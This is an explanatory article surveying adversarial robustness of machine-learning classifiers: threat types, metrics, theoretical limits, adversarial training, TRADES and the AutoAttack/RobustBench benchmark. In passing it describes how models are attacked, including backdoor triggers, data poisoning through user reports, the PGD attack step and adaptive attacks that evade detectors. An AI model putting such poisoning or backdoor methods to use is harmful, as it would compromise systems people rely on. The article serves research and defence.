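# Making AI models robust: data preparation, training, architecture and post-processing compared

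## What robustness is and where in a model's life it can be improved

Robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep performing well when its inputs, surroundings or training data are worse than its developers expected. A model is a program with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets by showing the program examples and correcting its errors. Most research on robustness concerns classifiers, models that label inputs such as photographs or emails. Developers usually measure a classifier on test examples from the same source as the training examples, so a high score holds only for inputs of that kind. Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues describe two failures of Tesla's driving software in *A.I. Robustness*, a 2024 survey in ACM Computing Surveys. The software mistook the moon for a yellow traffic light without anyone trying to fool it, and security researchers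 deliberately misled it with stickers on the ground.

Researchers disagree about how much the term "robustness" should cover. Tocchetti and colleagues found it ill-defined across the papers they collected. The general definition they report, insensitivity to miscalculated parameters, fits poorly with a literature that is mostly about damaged inputs. Ben Braiek and Khomh (2024), in *Machine Learning Robustness*, define it as stable performance under changes in the input data, but require that the range of changes and the tolerable loss of performance be specified. A model that supports clinical decisions can tolerate far less loss than a spam filter. Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, define robustness more narrowly as correct outputs under deliberate attack, which excludes natural changes in the data.

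A buyer or regulator therefore learns very little from the word "robust" alone. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, want each claim in a form an auditor can check, for example that a classifier keeps a stated minimum accuracy when its test images contain random noise of a stated severity. A classifier that passes this test may still fail on images with fog. Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of robustness. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, this requirement is currently due to apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems inside regulated products.

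### Four threats

Researchers have studied malicious changes to inputs the longest. Tekeste and colleagues trace the field back to work on spam filters, years before deep neural networks became common. Spammers would add harmless words to a message until the filter let it through. Interest grew sharply after 2014, when researchers showed that changes too small for a person to notice could mislead the best image classifiers of the day. The altered input is called an adversarial example. Ben Braiek and Khomh cite a case in which invisible noise on a medical image leads a model to label a mole as a malignant tumour.

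A phone photo taken in a dim room comes out grainy. Grain, blur, fog and heavy compression are common corruptions, which damage an ordinary input without anyone intending to make the model fail.

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it meets in use. For example, a diagnostic model trained at one hospital may do worse at another where the scanners are of a different make and the patients are older, even if every image is sharp. Many authors count corruptions as a form of shift, which is reasonable, since test images full of snow differ from training images without any. Separating the two is still useful because corruptions such as grain are easier to simulate than the conditions at another hospital.

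Data poisoning happens earlier, in the training data. If a spam filter retrains on its users' reports, for example, a spammer with enough accounts can mark his own messages as wanted mail, and the next version of the filter will learn from those reports. Tekeste and colleagues distinguish poisoning that only degrades a model from poisoning meant to cause particular errors, which sometimes uses only correctly labelled examples. In a backdoor attack, the planted examples teach the model to respond to a trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of a picture. The model behaves normally on inputs without the trigger, so an ordinary accuracy test will not reveal the problem.

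### Risk, budgets and attacks

The difference between ordinary and worst-case performance has a compact mathematical form. Let *f* be the model, *x* an input, *y* its correct label, and *L* the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. Ordinary risk is the expected loss over the inputs the model will meet, where *E* stands for that average:

ordinary risk = E[ L(f(x), y) ]

Worst-case risk lets an attacker add a change δ to each input before the model sees it:

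worst-case risk = E[ max L(f(x + δ), y) ], with the maximum over all δ of size at most ε

The limit ε is the perturbation budget. The maximum is inside the average, so the attacker chooses the most harmful change allowed for each input separately. This is much harder to withstand than random noise, where harmful and harmless changes average out.

The other threats alter different parts of the first formula. A corruption replaces *x* with a damaged version that nobody has optimised to fool the model. A distribution shift changes the population over which the loss is averaged, but not the individual inputs. Poisoning changes *f* itself by altering its training data. A defence can lower the loss under one of these threats without lowering it under the others. For example, *Defenses in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wu, Wei and colleagues, 2023) notes that training on adversarial examples works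 against malicious inputs at prediction time but may do nothing against a backdoor planted in the training data.

Researchers measure the size of a change with a norm, a rule that turns a set of changes into one number. Tocchetti and colleagues describe the usual choices for images. The L0 distance counts how many values have changed. L2 is the straight-line distance. L∞ (read "L-infinity") is the largest change to any single value. A common budget is 8/255 in L∞, which allows every colour value to move by up to eight steps on a scale from 0 to 255.

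Attack budgets in different norms have no exact equivalents. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels holds 3,072 values. If an attacker changes all of them by 8/255, the L2 distance is about 1.7, more than three times a common L2 budget of 0.5. An attacker can also use the entire L2 budget of 0.5 to change one value by half the brightness range, which is about 16 times the L∞ limit of 8/255. A model that resists attacks within one budget may therefore fail within the other, and a robustness percentage means little without its norm and ε. These budgets suit text poorly because replacing a word with a synonym has no natural size in either norm.

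Attackers also differ in what they know. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's architecture and weights, and can compute which direction of change raises the loss fastest. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and read the outputs, sometimes with a limit on the number of queries. An adaptive attack is designed for the particular defence under test, which is not true of every white-box attack. If a defender compresses every image before classifying it, a standard white-box attack may fail only because the compression step gives it no usable direction to follow, while an attacker who plans for compression can find a way around it. If the defence is a detector, the adaptive attacker searches for a change that fools the classifier without triggering the detector.

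### What the percentages measure

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after a stated attack within a stated budget. Attack success rate measures how often the attack succeeds, and its definition varies from study to study.

If a classifier labels 95 of 100 test images correctly and an attack turns 50 of those 95 into errors, its clean accuracy is 95% and its robust accuracy is 45%. Researchers who count only the images the model first got right would report an attack success rate of about 53%. Those who count every wrong answer after the attack, including the five that were already wrong, would report 55%. In work on language models, the unit is often an attempt to obtain a forbidden answer, so the success rate also depends on the criteria for judging an attempt successful.

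Robust accuracy measured with an attack is an upper limit on the true value. The maximum in the worst-case formula is too hard to compute exactly for most large networks, so researchers run a search and use the worst change it finds. A better search can only lower the figure. Certified accuracy gives a lower limit, because it counts only inputs for which a proof, or a high-confidence statistical guarantee, rules out any successful change within the budget.

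Ben Braiek and Khomh describe a robustness score that should be read with caution. It divides accuracy on altered data by accuracy on clean data, and a value near one counts as robust. The classifier above scores 0.47. A second classifier that falls from 60% to 40% scores 0.67 and appears much more robust, although it is less accurate than the first both before and after the attack. The ratio can favor a less accurate model because that model has less accuracy to lose. Effective robustness, a measure for shifted data, partly addresses this problem by measuring how far a model's accuracy exceeds what its ordinary accuracy would predict.

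Much of the evidence on these questions comes from two collections of labelled photographs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as cat, ship and truck. Researchers train on 50,000 of them and test on the other 10,000. Many experiments use CIFAR-10 because training on it takes little compute. ImageNet, in its usual form, has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, including more than a hundred breeds of dog. Networks commonly take its images at 224 by 224 pixels, which gives 49 times as many values per image as in CIFAR-10. The finer classes also make errors easier to provoke, since mistaking one terrier breed for another after a small change to the image counts as much as mistaking a ship for a frog. Results on CIFAR-10 do not necessarily hold on ImageNet, and results on either are weak evidence about models for email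 or speech.

### Four stages of intervention

Tocchetti and colleagues sort methods for improving robustness into three groups: processing the training data, designing robustness into the model, and post-processing a trained model. They gathered about 100,000 records from four bibliographic databases, removed duplicates and irrelevant work, analysed 560 papers and summarised around 370 of them. Their search ended in July 2022, so the papers predate the wide public use of chatbots and the filters now used with them.

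Their middle group contains both training procedures and network designs, which are worth separating for two reasons. First, an experimenter can vary one while holding the other fixed; Wu and colleagues report that different architectures often differ significantly in robustness even with identical training data and algorithms. Second, a wider network needs more computation for every prediction, whereas a changed training objective adds none once training has ended. Splitting the group gives four stages.

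Data preparation covers choosing, cleaning, filtering, augmenting or synthesising the training examples. Adding rotated copies of the photographs is a simple case.

During training, engineers change the loss, the optimisation, or the examples generated as the model learns. The best-known method is adversarial training, which alters the inputs at each step to raise the model's error as far as possible within a set limit on the changes, then trains the model on the altered inputs.

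Architecture means the form and size of the network, regardless of how it is trained. One intervention is to use a smoother activation function, the rule by which each unit turns its input into an output. Wu and colleagues cite evidence that smooth activation functions weaken adversarial attacks.

Post-processing covers everything done after training, including editing the weights, cleaning inputs at prediction time, voting over several runs and filtering outputs. Tocchetti and colleagues describe work on text classifiers in which an attacker could reduce a classifier to random guessing by altering just two characters per sentence. To counter this, the researchers left the classifier unchanged and attached a second model that recognises the intended words before the classifier reads them.

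The stages available depend largely on who is defending the model. A laboratory that trains its own model can work on all four. A company that downloads a finished model cannot change the original data or training, and may have only a small set of clean examples to check for a backdoor. It can retrain the model if it has the resources, but otherwise it can only use post-processing.

### Where authors draw the lines

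Surveys assign the same methods to different stages. Wu and colleagues divide a model's life into pre-training, training, post-training, deployment and inference (the moment of prediction). They put architecture in pre-training, alongside the cleaning of training data, because a developer has to choose the network before training it. Owotogbe and colleagues instead list changes of architecture among the things developers do during training. Wu and colleagues include a separate deployment stage mainly to cover weight attacks, in which someone tampers with the stored weights of a model already in service. The three-part division has no separate stage for these attacks.

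The word "preprocessing" is more confusing because it can refer to changing either the training data or the inputs of a trained model. Tekeste and colleagues mean the latter when they write that purification techniques "pre-process incoming data" to remove possible adversarial changes. A reader could easily confuse this with cleaning a training set, but only purification adds work to every prediction. Tekeste and colleagues classify purification under model evaluation and testing, while Wu and colleagues classify it under inference.

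Researchers also classify randomised smoothing in different ways. The method adds random noise to many copies of an input and takes a vote among the model's answers. Ben Braiek and Khomh group it with adversarial training as a "model-centric" method, separate from post-training methods such as pruning. Tekeste and colleagues discuss it under both training and evaluation.

These disagreements matter for any comparison of stages, because moving purification from one column to another completely changes the apparent overhead of "preprocessing". Classifying each method by the stage at which someone applies it, whatever its name, removes most of the confusion. By this rule, purifying an input before a prediction and taking the vote in randomised smoothing are both post-processing. Training the network on noisy images to prepare it for the vote is a separate intervention at an earlier stage.

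Some methods still need care to classify. STRIP, a backdoor test, overlays clean pictures on a suspect image and checks whether the model's answer stays suspiciously constant. Tekeste and colleagues list it both as a way to clean training data and as a detector for incoming inputs. Under the rule, the first use is data preparation and the second is post-processing, and the two should be assessed separately. Augmentation counts as data preparation even though software often generates random rotations during training, because the rotations do not depend on the state of the model. Adversarial training belongs to the training stage because its examples are computed from the current weights and cannot be prepared beforehand.

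### The costs to compare

Every remedy has drawbacks, and five kinds recur. The first is a loss of clean accuracy, which is accuracy on ordinary inputs. The clean-accuracy gap is the defended model's clean accuracy minus that of a comparable undefended model, so a gap of minus ten points means ten more errors in every hundred ordinary inputs. This can be the largest drawback for a service that attackers rarely target.

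A defence can add computation once, during training, or every time the model makes a prediction. Researchers count computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. (FLOPS, with a capital S, usually means operations per second and describes hardware.) Taking a vote over 1,000 noisy copies of an input multiplies the work per prediction roughly a thousandfold. After enough queries, the computation added to predictions may exceed that of a large training run. It also makes users wait longer. Tekeste and colleagues note that modern purifiers built on diffusion models, the technique behind many image generators, have lengthened the time per prediction by orders of magnitude.

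Some methods need extra data, which someone must collect, label or generate. The cost varies widely by field. Photographs of cats are nearly free, but there may be fewer labelled scans of a rare tumour than a method requires.

Finally, any defence that rejects suspicious inputs or outputs will sometimes reject legitimate ones. Even a low false-alarm rate can produce many false alarms. Suppose a service receives a million inputs a day, of which 100 are malicious, and its detector catches 95 of those but also flags 1% of the legitimate inputs. It will stop about 10,000 legitimate inputs a day, and fewer than one in a hundred alarms will be real. Robust accuracy on a test set containing only attacks does not measure this, so a fair trial of a detector has to include ordinary traffic in realistic proportions.

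## What theorems say about data, model size and accuracy

Robust training usually lowers clean accuracy and requires more data and larger networks. Theorems can show whether better methods would avoid these drawbacks, which experiments alone cannot do, but only for data that meet the theorems' assumptions. The best-known results concern artificial data simple enough to analyse by hand.

### A task on which accuracy and robustness conflict

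*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a task with two equally common classes, labelled +1 and −1. Every input has one strong feature, which equals the label with probability *p*, and a large number *d* of weak ones. Each weak feature is the label times a small number η, plus random noise of variance 1, so one alone barely helps to tell the classes apart. Averaging many weak features reduces the noise. If η is at least 3/√*d*, a classifier that ignores the strong feature and averages the weak ones has a clean accuracy above 99%.

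The attacker may change every feature by up to 2η. This barely affects the strong feature, but it moves the mean of each weak feature from η to −η (or the reverse), exactly where it would lie for the other class. Under these assumptions, any classifier with a clean error rate *e* satisfies

robust accuracy ≤ *e* × *p* / (1 − *p*)

With *p* = 0.95, the multiplier is 19, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy has at most 76% robust accuracy. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% clean and 95% robust accuracy.

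The limit comes from inputs on which the strong feature points to one class and the weak features to the other. These conflicts make up 5% of clean inputs, where the weak features are right, and 95% of attacked inputs, where the strong feature is right. The conflicting inputs look the same in both cases, so the classifier must treat them the same way. If it can misclassify only 1% of clean inputs, it can follow the strong feature in at most a fifth of the conflicts. Under attack, it is then right on at most a fifth of 95%, or 19%, of inputs. More training data would not help, because the limit applies even to a classifier designed with full knowledge of the distribution.

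Tsipras and colleagues found some signs of the same mechanism in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. An ordinary linear classifier gave weight even to weakly predictive pixels, while a robust one did not. Adversarial training raised clean accuracy when there were few training examples, most clearly on MNIST, but lowered it when the training set was large.

### Whether real images have this conflict

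In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured how far apart the classes lie in four image collections: MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographed house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (a selection of ImageNet classes). For every training image, they found the closest training image with a different label, using L∞ distance with brightness scaled from 0 to 1.

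| Collection | Usual attack budget | Smallest distance between classes | Distance divided by budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 7.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 6.8 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 3.0 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 36 |

Perfect accuracy and robustness require the distance between classes to be more than twice the size of the change to the input. If two classes lie at least 2*r* apart, no change smaller than *r* can bring an input closer to the wrong class. Yang and colleagues proved that a classifier that assigns each input to the class with the nearest possible member is then perfectly accurate and perfectly robust up to *r*. The task of Tsipras and colleagues doesn't meet this condition because it uses Gaussian noise, which has no upper limit, so the classes overlap. Yang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness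 in image classification comes from current training methods and is not inherent.

Their measurements cover only samples, whereas the theorem covers every image a class could contain. They also had to exclude a few images, such as an SVHN photograph that appears more than once with different labels. This matters little on the benchmarks, since test images lie slightly further still from training images of other classes. A more serious limitation is that the classifier in the proof uses the full extent of each class, which nobody has. A developer with 50,000 images has to infer the rest, and a new cat picture can be far from every known dog picture without being near any known cat picture.

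Yang and colleagues therefore have a strong case that robust and accurate classifiers exist for these collections, but knowing that they exist does not tell us how to find them. In their own experiments, an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network correctly classified about 93% of attacked training images but only 43.5% of attacked test images. Adding dropout, which switches off random units during training, sometimes narrowed such gaps considerably. On SVHN, it cut the gap from 33 points to 8 for TRADES, a training method that penalises changes in the model's answers near each example. None of the robust methods matched the accuracy of ordinary training on clean CIFAR-10 images. *VanillaBench* (2026) reports that this gap in clean accuracy has since narrowed but remains substantial.

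In *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) considered two classes and a classifier that can draw any boundary between them. They assumed that the classes have continuous densities and that one class becomes steadily more likely than the other as an input moves away from the most accurate boundary. Under these assumptions, the most robust boundary stays within a constant times √ε of the most accurate one, where ε is the perturbation budget, or within a constant times ε if the most accurate boundary is smooth.

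Morris and colleagues describe an earlier theorem by Tsipras and colleagues as a limit on linear classifiers, but it covers any classifier. The two results are still compatible because the strong feature in the earlier theorem's task takes only two values, so it has no continuous density.

The new guarantee is weak for photographs. It limits how far the boundary moves, but not how many errors that movement causes, and for smooth boundaries its constant grows in proportion to the number of dimensions. In the version for finite training sets, the number of examples needed grows exponentially with the dimension. For images with 3,072 values and a budget of 8/255, the formula gives more than 10^6,900 examples. Nobody has shown that so many are necessary, but the proof assumes them, so it offers little assurance about a model trained on 50,000.

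By contrast, *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that a loss of clean accuracy can persist with unlimited data. Linear transformers are simplified versions of the networks behind language models, and here they classify an input using labelled examples supplied with it. When each class is a Gaussian cloud, adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by a fixed amount in all but one special case. Gaussian clouds overlap, like the classes Tsipras and colleagues studied. Whether the trade-off is inherent therefore seems to depend mostly on whether an attacker can, within the budget, move inputs to where the other class is more likely. Attackers appear unable to do this on the standard image benchmarks, but they could well be able to on scans in which early disease looks almost like healthy tissue.

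### How many examples robust learning needs

A robust classifier may exist and still be impossible to learn from the available data. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved this for two Gaussian clouds with opposite centres. Each of the *d* coordinates of a centre is about 1 in size, and the noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation of about *d* to the power 1/4. A single labelled example is enough to learn a linear classifier with 1% clean error. Reaching 1% robust error against L∞ changes of size ε takes on the order of ε²√*d* examples, unless ε is very small. If the number of examples is smaller than this by a factor of about log *d*, every algorithm has an expected robust error close to one half, no better than always giving the same answer.

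A rough calculation shows where ε²√*d* comes from. A learner with one example can use that example's coordinates as the classifier's weights. Most of each weight is noise, but on a clean input the noise in different coordinates largely cancels, and the faint signal adds up to about *d*. An attacker who knows the weights can push every coordinate in the harmful direction, so nothing cancels. The damage is about ε × *d* × (size of a typical weight), and since that size is about *d* to the power 1/4, the damage easily exceeds the signal. Averaging *n* examples divides the noise in the weights, and so roughly the damage, by √*n*. The signal exceeds the damage once √*n* is larger than ε times *d* to the power 1/4, or equivalently once *n* is larger than ε²√*d*.

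The requirement grows with image size. An ImageNet picture holds 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 one, so the formula gives a requirement of seven times as many examples at the same ε. Real photographs don't follow a Gaussian distribution, however, and the requirement can depend heavily on the distribution. In a second model by Schmidt and colleagues, every coordinate is either +1 or −1. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust, but rounding each incoming value to the nearer of +1 and −1 removes the extra requirement. MNIST digits are almost black and white, and adding such a rounding step to a network greatly reduced the data it needed on MNIST, so success there is weak evidence that a method will work on colour photographs.

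Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, proved that none of the extra examples need labels in the case of the Gaussian clouds. Their procedure, self-training, fits a first classifier to the few labelled examples that suffice for reasonable clean accuracy, uses it to label a large unlabelled set, and trains a final classifier on those guesses. The first classifier may mislabel up to a third of the inputs, but most of its guesses are right. Averaging over enough examples therefore cancels the noise and gives the final classifier nearly the right direction.

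Unlabelled data reduces the number of labels needed, but not the total number of examples. Carmon and colleagues' method needs the same order of total examples as a learner with full labels, and the sufficient number in their theorem has a constant of 288 where the labelled version has 4, though neither constant is necessarily the smallest possible. Irrelevant data increases the number needed. If only half of the unlabelled examples belong to the task, the learner needs twice as many relevant ones, and so four times as many in total. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) and *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019) reached similar conclusions independently.

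The results of Schmidt, Carmon and their colleagues are the main theoretical case for working on robustness at the data preparation stage. For Gaussian clouds, no change to the training procedure or the architecture can make up for missing examples, but the added examples can be unlabelled. Some of the need for data comes from requiring protection against every possible change. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes constructed problems in which protection against all but a small fraction of changes takes no more examples than ordinary learning. Protection against every change can take far more, and for some problems no number of examples is enough.

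### How large a robust model must be

In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, Bubeck and Sellke (2021) asked how many weights a model needs to fit its training data smoothly. They measured smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, Lip(*f*), which is the largest ratio of a change in the model's output to the change in the input that causes it. If this constant is small, a small change to an input cannot change the output much.

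The theorem has three assumptions. The model has *m* weights of limited size, and its output varies smoothly with them. The labels contain noise, meaning that even the best predictor would have some error, and the model fits the training data more closely than that noise should allow. The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, a property of many high-dimensional distributions under which any smooth function has nearly the same value on almost all inputs. High-dimensional Gaussians and points spread evenly over a sphere have this property. For *n* training points in *d* dimensions, then, with high probability and apart from logarithmic factors,

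Lip(*f*) ≥ constant × √(*nd* / *m*)

A model trained on *n* examples with *d* input dimensions needs on the order of *n* times *d* weights to fit the data while keeping its Lipschitz constant at a modest fixed value. Fitting the data alone takes only about *n* weights.

The proof starts with a single smooth function and random labels of +1 and −1. By isoperimetry, the function is nearly constant, so it very rarely gets both kinds of label right. The probability that it fits all *n* points is at most about exp(−*nd*/Lip(*f*)²). A model with *m* weights can represent roughly exp(*m*) noticeably different functions, so one of them is likely to fit only if *m* is at least about *nd*/Lip(*f*)². A model of about this size is also enough for the idealised data, because it can store all *n* points, with *d* values each, and place a smooth bump of the right height on each.

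For CIFAR-10, *n* times *d* is 50,000 × 3,072, or about 154 million. By the formula, reducing a network to a hundredth of that size raises the lower limit on its Lipschitz constant tenfold. The proved bound is far too imprecise to size a real network, so 154 million is not an estimate of how large a CIFAR-10 classifier must be to become robust. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) proves a version with every constant written out, including a factor of 1/512. Even with the noise term as large as the theorem allows and the isoperimetry constant set to 1, that version forces the Lipschitz constant above 1 only for networks with fewer than 600 weights, though Peter did not try to find the best constants.

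The right value of *d* is uncertain too. Neighbouring pixels resemble each other, so photographs vary in far fewer independent ways than they have pixel values. Bubeck and Sellke cited estimates of slightly more than 10 effective dimensions for MNIST and about 40 for ImageNet. If CIFAR-10 also had 40, the product would fall from 154 million to 2 million. Bubeck and Sellke suggested that robust ImageNet models might need 10 to 100 billion weights, based on the full collection of about 14 million images and an assumed effective dimension in the thousands. They called their whole comparison with real data highly speculative. With 40 dimensions, the same calculation gives about 560 million weights, a size that robustly trained networks had already reached.

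Other assumptions limit what the law implies for practice. It concerns fit to the training data and input changes measured in L2, whereas most benchmarks report robust accuracy on test images under L∞ attacks. A developer can avoid this limit by stopping training before the model begins to fit noise. Compressing a large robust network into a small one barely helps, because the small network is subject to nearly the same limit. The factor *d* also requires the isoperimetry assumption. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops it, and the corresponding bound, as Peter restates it, shrinks to the order of √(*n*/*m*).

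Later proofs have extended the law without making it a better predictor. Peter showed that it also holds for time-ordered inputs that are not independent. Shmalo (2026), in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, removed the limit on weight size for an important class of two-layer networks, although three-layer networks do need it. von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, extended the law to classifiers, for which the Lipschitz constant is a poor measure because rescaling the scores can shrink it without changing any answers. They instead used the average distance from an input to the nearest point where the answer changes, though this average can be large even when many inputs lie close to such a point. They again found that keeping the distance large while fitting noisy data takes on the order of *n* times *d* weights.

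Size alone does not guarantee robustness. Peter cites work showing that random-feature models, in which training adjusts only the last layer, stay fragile however large they grow. Kim, Moon and Yun (2025), in *The Cost of Robustness*, counted the weights a network needs to fit *n* points and keep its answer constant within a given L2 distance of each point. If that distance is a small enough fraction of half the gap between classes, robustness requires no extra weights, apart from logarithmic factors. For a dataset the size of CIFAR-10, their proof covers only fractions below about one in 14 million. The number of weights needed rises as the fraction grows.

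Robustness on new inputs may take far larger networks than robustness on the training set. *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2022) examines how large a network must be to represent the robust classifier that, as Yang and colleagues showed, always exists when classes are well separated. For the training set, about *n* times *d* weights are enough, where *n* is the number of training examples and *d* is the number of input dimensions. For low robust error on new inputs, the hardest cases need a number of weights exponential in *d*, even when a flat boundary separates the classes. The flat boundary can pass so close to many inputs that a tiny change moves them across it, so a robust boundary has to bend around them all. If the data vary in only *k* dimensions, the number is exponential in *k* instead, which is much smaller but still grows quickly.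 These are worst cases, and photographs may be easier, but the theorem shows that wide separation between classes is not enough to make a robust classifier practical.

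## Benchmarks of adversarial training and its cost in accuracy

Adversarial training is the most widely studied practical method for making classifiers robust. It aims to minimise the worst-case risk directly. An inner loop searches for the most harmful change to each image, and an outer loop updates the weights.

### The inner search and the outer update

The search usually uses projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from a small random change δ and repeats this step, often ten times:

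δ ← clip( δ + α × sign(∇L(f(x + δ), y)), −ε, ε )

For each colour value in the image, the gradient ∇L gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that value increased. The search moves up the gradient, so "descent" is a misnomer here. The sign function keeps only whether that rate is positive or negative, so every value moves by the same step size α. The clip is the projection, which reduces any change larger than the budget ε to ε. With a budget of 8/255 and a step of 2/255, if a value has already changed by 7/255, another step in the same direction would bring the change to 9/255, and the clip reduces it to 8/255. Under an L2 budget, the projection scales down the whole change until its length is ε.

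The outer step then treats δ as fixed and updates the weights *w* at a learning rate η:

w ← w − η × ∇L(f(x + δ), y), with the gradient now taken over the weights

If δ is the worst change within the budget, this update also lowers the worst-case loss. A weak search leaves the model poorly defended, because the model learns to withstand only the changes that the search finds.

The search accounts for most of the computation. Running an image through the network, passing the gradient back through the layers, and computing the gradient for the weights each take roughly one unit of work, so an ordinary training iteration takes three units. A search step needs only the first two operations, so ten steps and one weight update take 23 units, nearly eight times as much as an ordinary iteration. Software that also computes the weight gradients at every search step takes 33 units, or eleven times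 as much, so nine times is a fair middle figure.

Faster searches can save most of this work, but they are less reliable. *FreeAT* uses each gradient calculation twice, once to alter the images and once to update the weights. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compares it with ten-step training on CIFAR-10, using the same small network. At 8/255, FreeAT reached a robust accuracy of 40.2%, compared with 47.0% for ten-step training. At 16/255, FreeAT fell to zero, while ten-step training reached 22.3%. N-FGSM, which takes a single step from a noisy starting point, came much closer to ten-step training on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, with 22.7% against 23.8% at 8/255. However, it also fell to zero at 32/255.

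### Choosing the budget

The developer has to choose ε before training, and a larger ε lowers clean accuracy more. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, trained the same 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with five values of ε and attacked each version with 20 steps of PGD.

| Training budget | Clean accuracy | Under attack at 1/255 | At 4/255 | At 8/255 |
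|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.1% | 57.9% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 1/255 | 93.1% | 86.8% | 51.0% | 20.5% |
| 2/255 | 91.1% | 85.8% | 61.4% | 28.7% |
| 4/255 | 88.5% | 83.9% | 65.5% | 36.6% |
| 8/255 | 84.1% | 80.3% | 65.7% | 43.1% |

Training for the usual benchmark budget of 8/255 lowered clean accuracy by 11 points. Training for 1/255 lowered it by two points and gave the best protection against attacks of that size. A developer who expects attacks of 4/255 gains almost no protection by training for 8/255 instead of 4/255, and loses another four points of clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100, training the same network for 8/255 lowered clean accuracy from 75.4% to 55.6%.

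Hou and Liu also propose a network that takes the expected attack budget as an additional input, which adds 4.6% to the number of weights. It had 93.9% clean accuracy when set for no attack and 45.2% robust accuracy when set for 8/255. A service would have to know which inputs were malicious to get both figures, because they come from different settings. However, Hou and Liu report that the network still performs well when the setting doesn't match the attack.

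### TRADES

Standard adversarial training uses only the altered images. TRADES keeps the clean image in the loss and adds a penalty for changing the answer:

TRADES loss = L(f(x), y) + β × max KL( f(x), f(x + δ) ), with the maximum over all δ within the budget

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of class probabilities are. The first term rewards correct answers on ordinary images, and the second rewards giving the same answer anywhere within the budget, whether or not it is right. The second term doesn't involve the label *y*, so it can also use unlabelled images. When the weight β is zero, the loss is the same as in ordinary training, and a large β gives stable answers more weight than correct ones.

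When Hou and Liu raised the weight from 0.2 to 2 on their 18-layer network, clean accuracy fell from 91.5% to 81.9% and robust accuracy at 8/255 rose from 3.3% to 41.5%. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* reports the same pattern on two networks when the trade-off parameter of a different method was raised.

It is less clear that TRADES offers a better trade-off between clean and robust accuracy than changing the perturbation budget in standard adversarial training. In Hou and Liu's experiment, standard training with a budget of 1/255 beat TRADES with the lighter weight on both measures, and a budget of 8/255 did the same against the heavier weight. They also cite earlier work in which adjusting the budget gave comparable trade-offs. TRADES does better on the public leaderboard. A late-2020 copy of RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness* lists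 it at 53.1% robust accuracy, nine points above the original 2018 version of PGD training on the same architecture, with about two points less clean accuracy. However, those two entries came from different laboratories and may differ in more than the loss.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Robust accuracies from different papers are hard to compare when researchers choose their own attacks. AutoAttack removes most of that choice by running four attacks with fixed settings. Two of them, APGD-CE and APGD-DLR, are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and maximize different loss functions. FAB looks for the smallest change to the image that changes the model's prediction. Square Attack uses only the model's outputs. It tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that bring the model closer to an error. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if all four attacks fail on it.

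*RobustBench* shows the value of a stronger attack on the first 50 CIFAR-10 test images, using a network that Carmon and colleagues trained with unlabelled data. The network classified 58% of the images correctly under plain PGD and 54% under APGD-CE. APGD-DLR then caused one more error, which lowered accuracy to 52%. On the full test set, the network's accuracy under the complete AutoAttack is 59.5%, which is higher only because 50 images are a small sample.

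Small changes to the test procedure still matter at the top of the ranking. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out the FAB attack as too weak to matter and tests on a fixed quarter of the images. Its figures are about half a point higher than the leaderboard's for the same models, which is more than the gap between some neighbouring entries.

RobustBench, a leaderboard run by Croce and colleagues, tests submitted models with AutoAttack and publishes the models so others can test them. It accepts only defences that give an attacker a usable gradient, contain no randomness, and run no optimisation when making a prediction. Except for some that come with proofs, defences that break these rules often obstruct the attacker's search without making the model much more robust. If someone finds a stronger attack on a model, the leaderboard lists the lower figure as its "best known"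 robust accuracy.

The standard test revealed that several published defences were weak. In the late-2020 results, four of them classified less than 2% of test images correctly under attack, and one classified none correctly. The best entry at that time had 65.9% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255.

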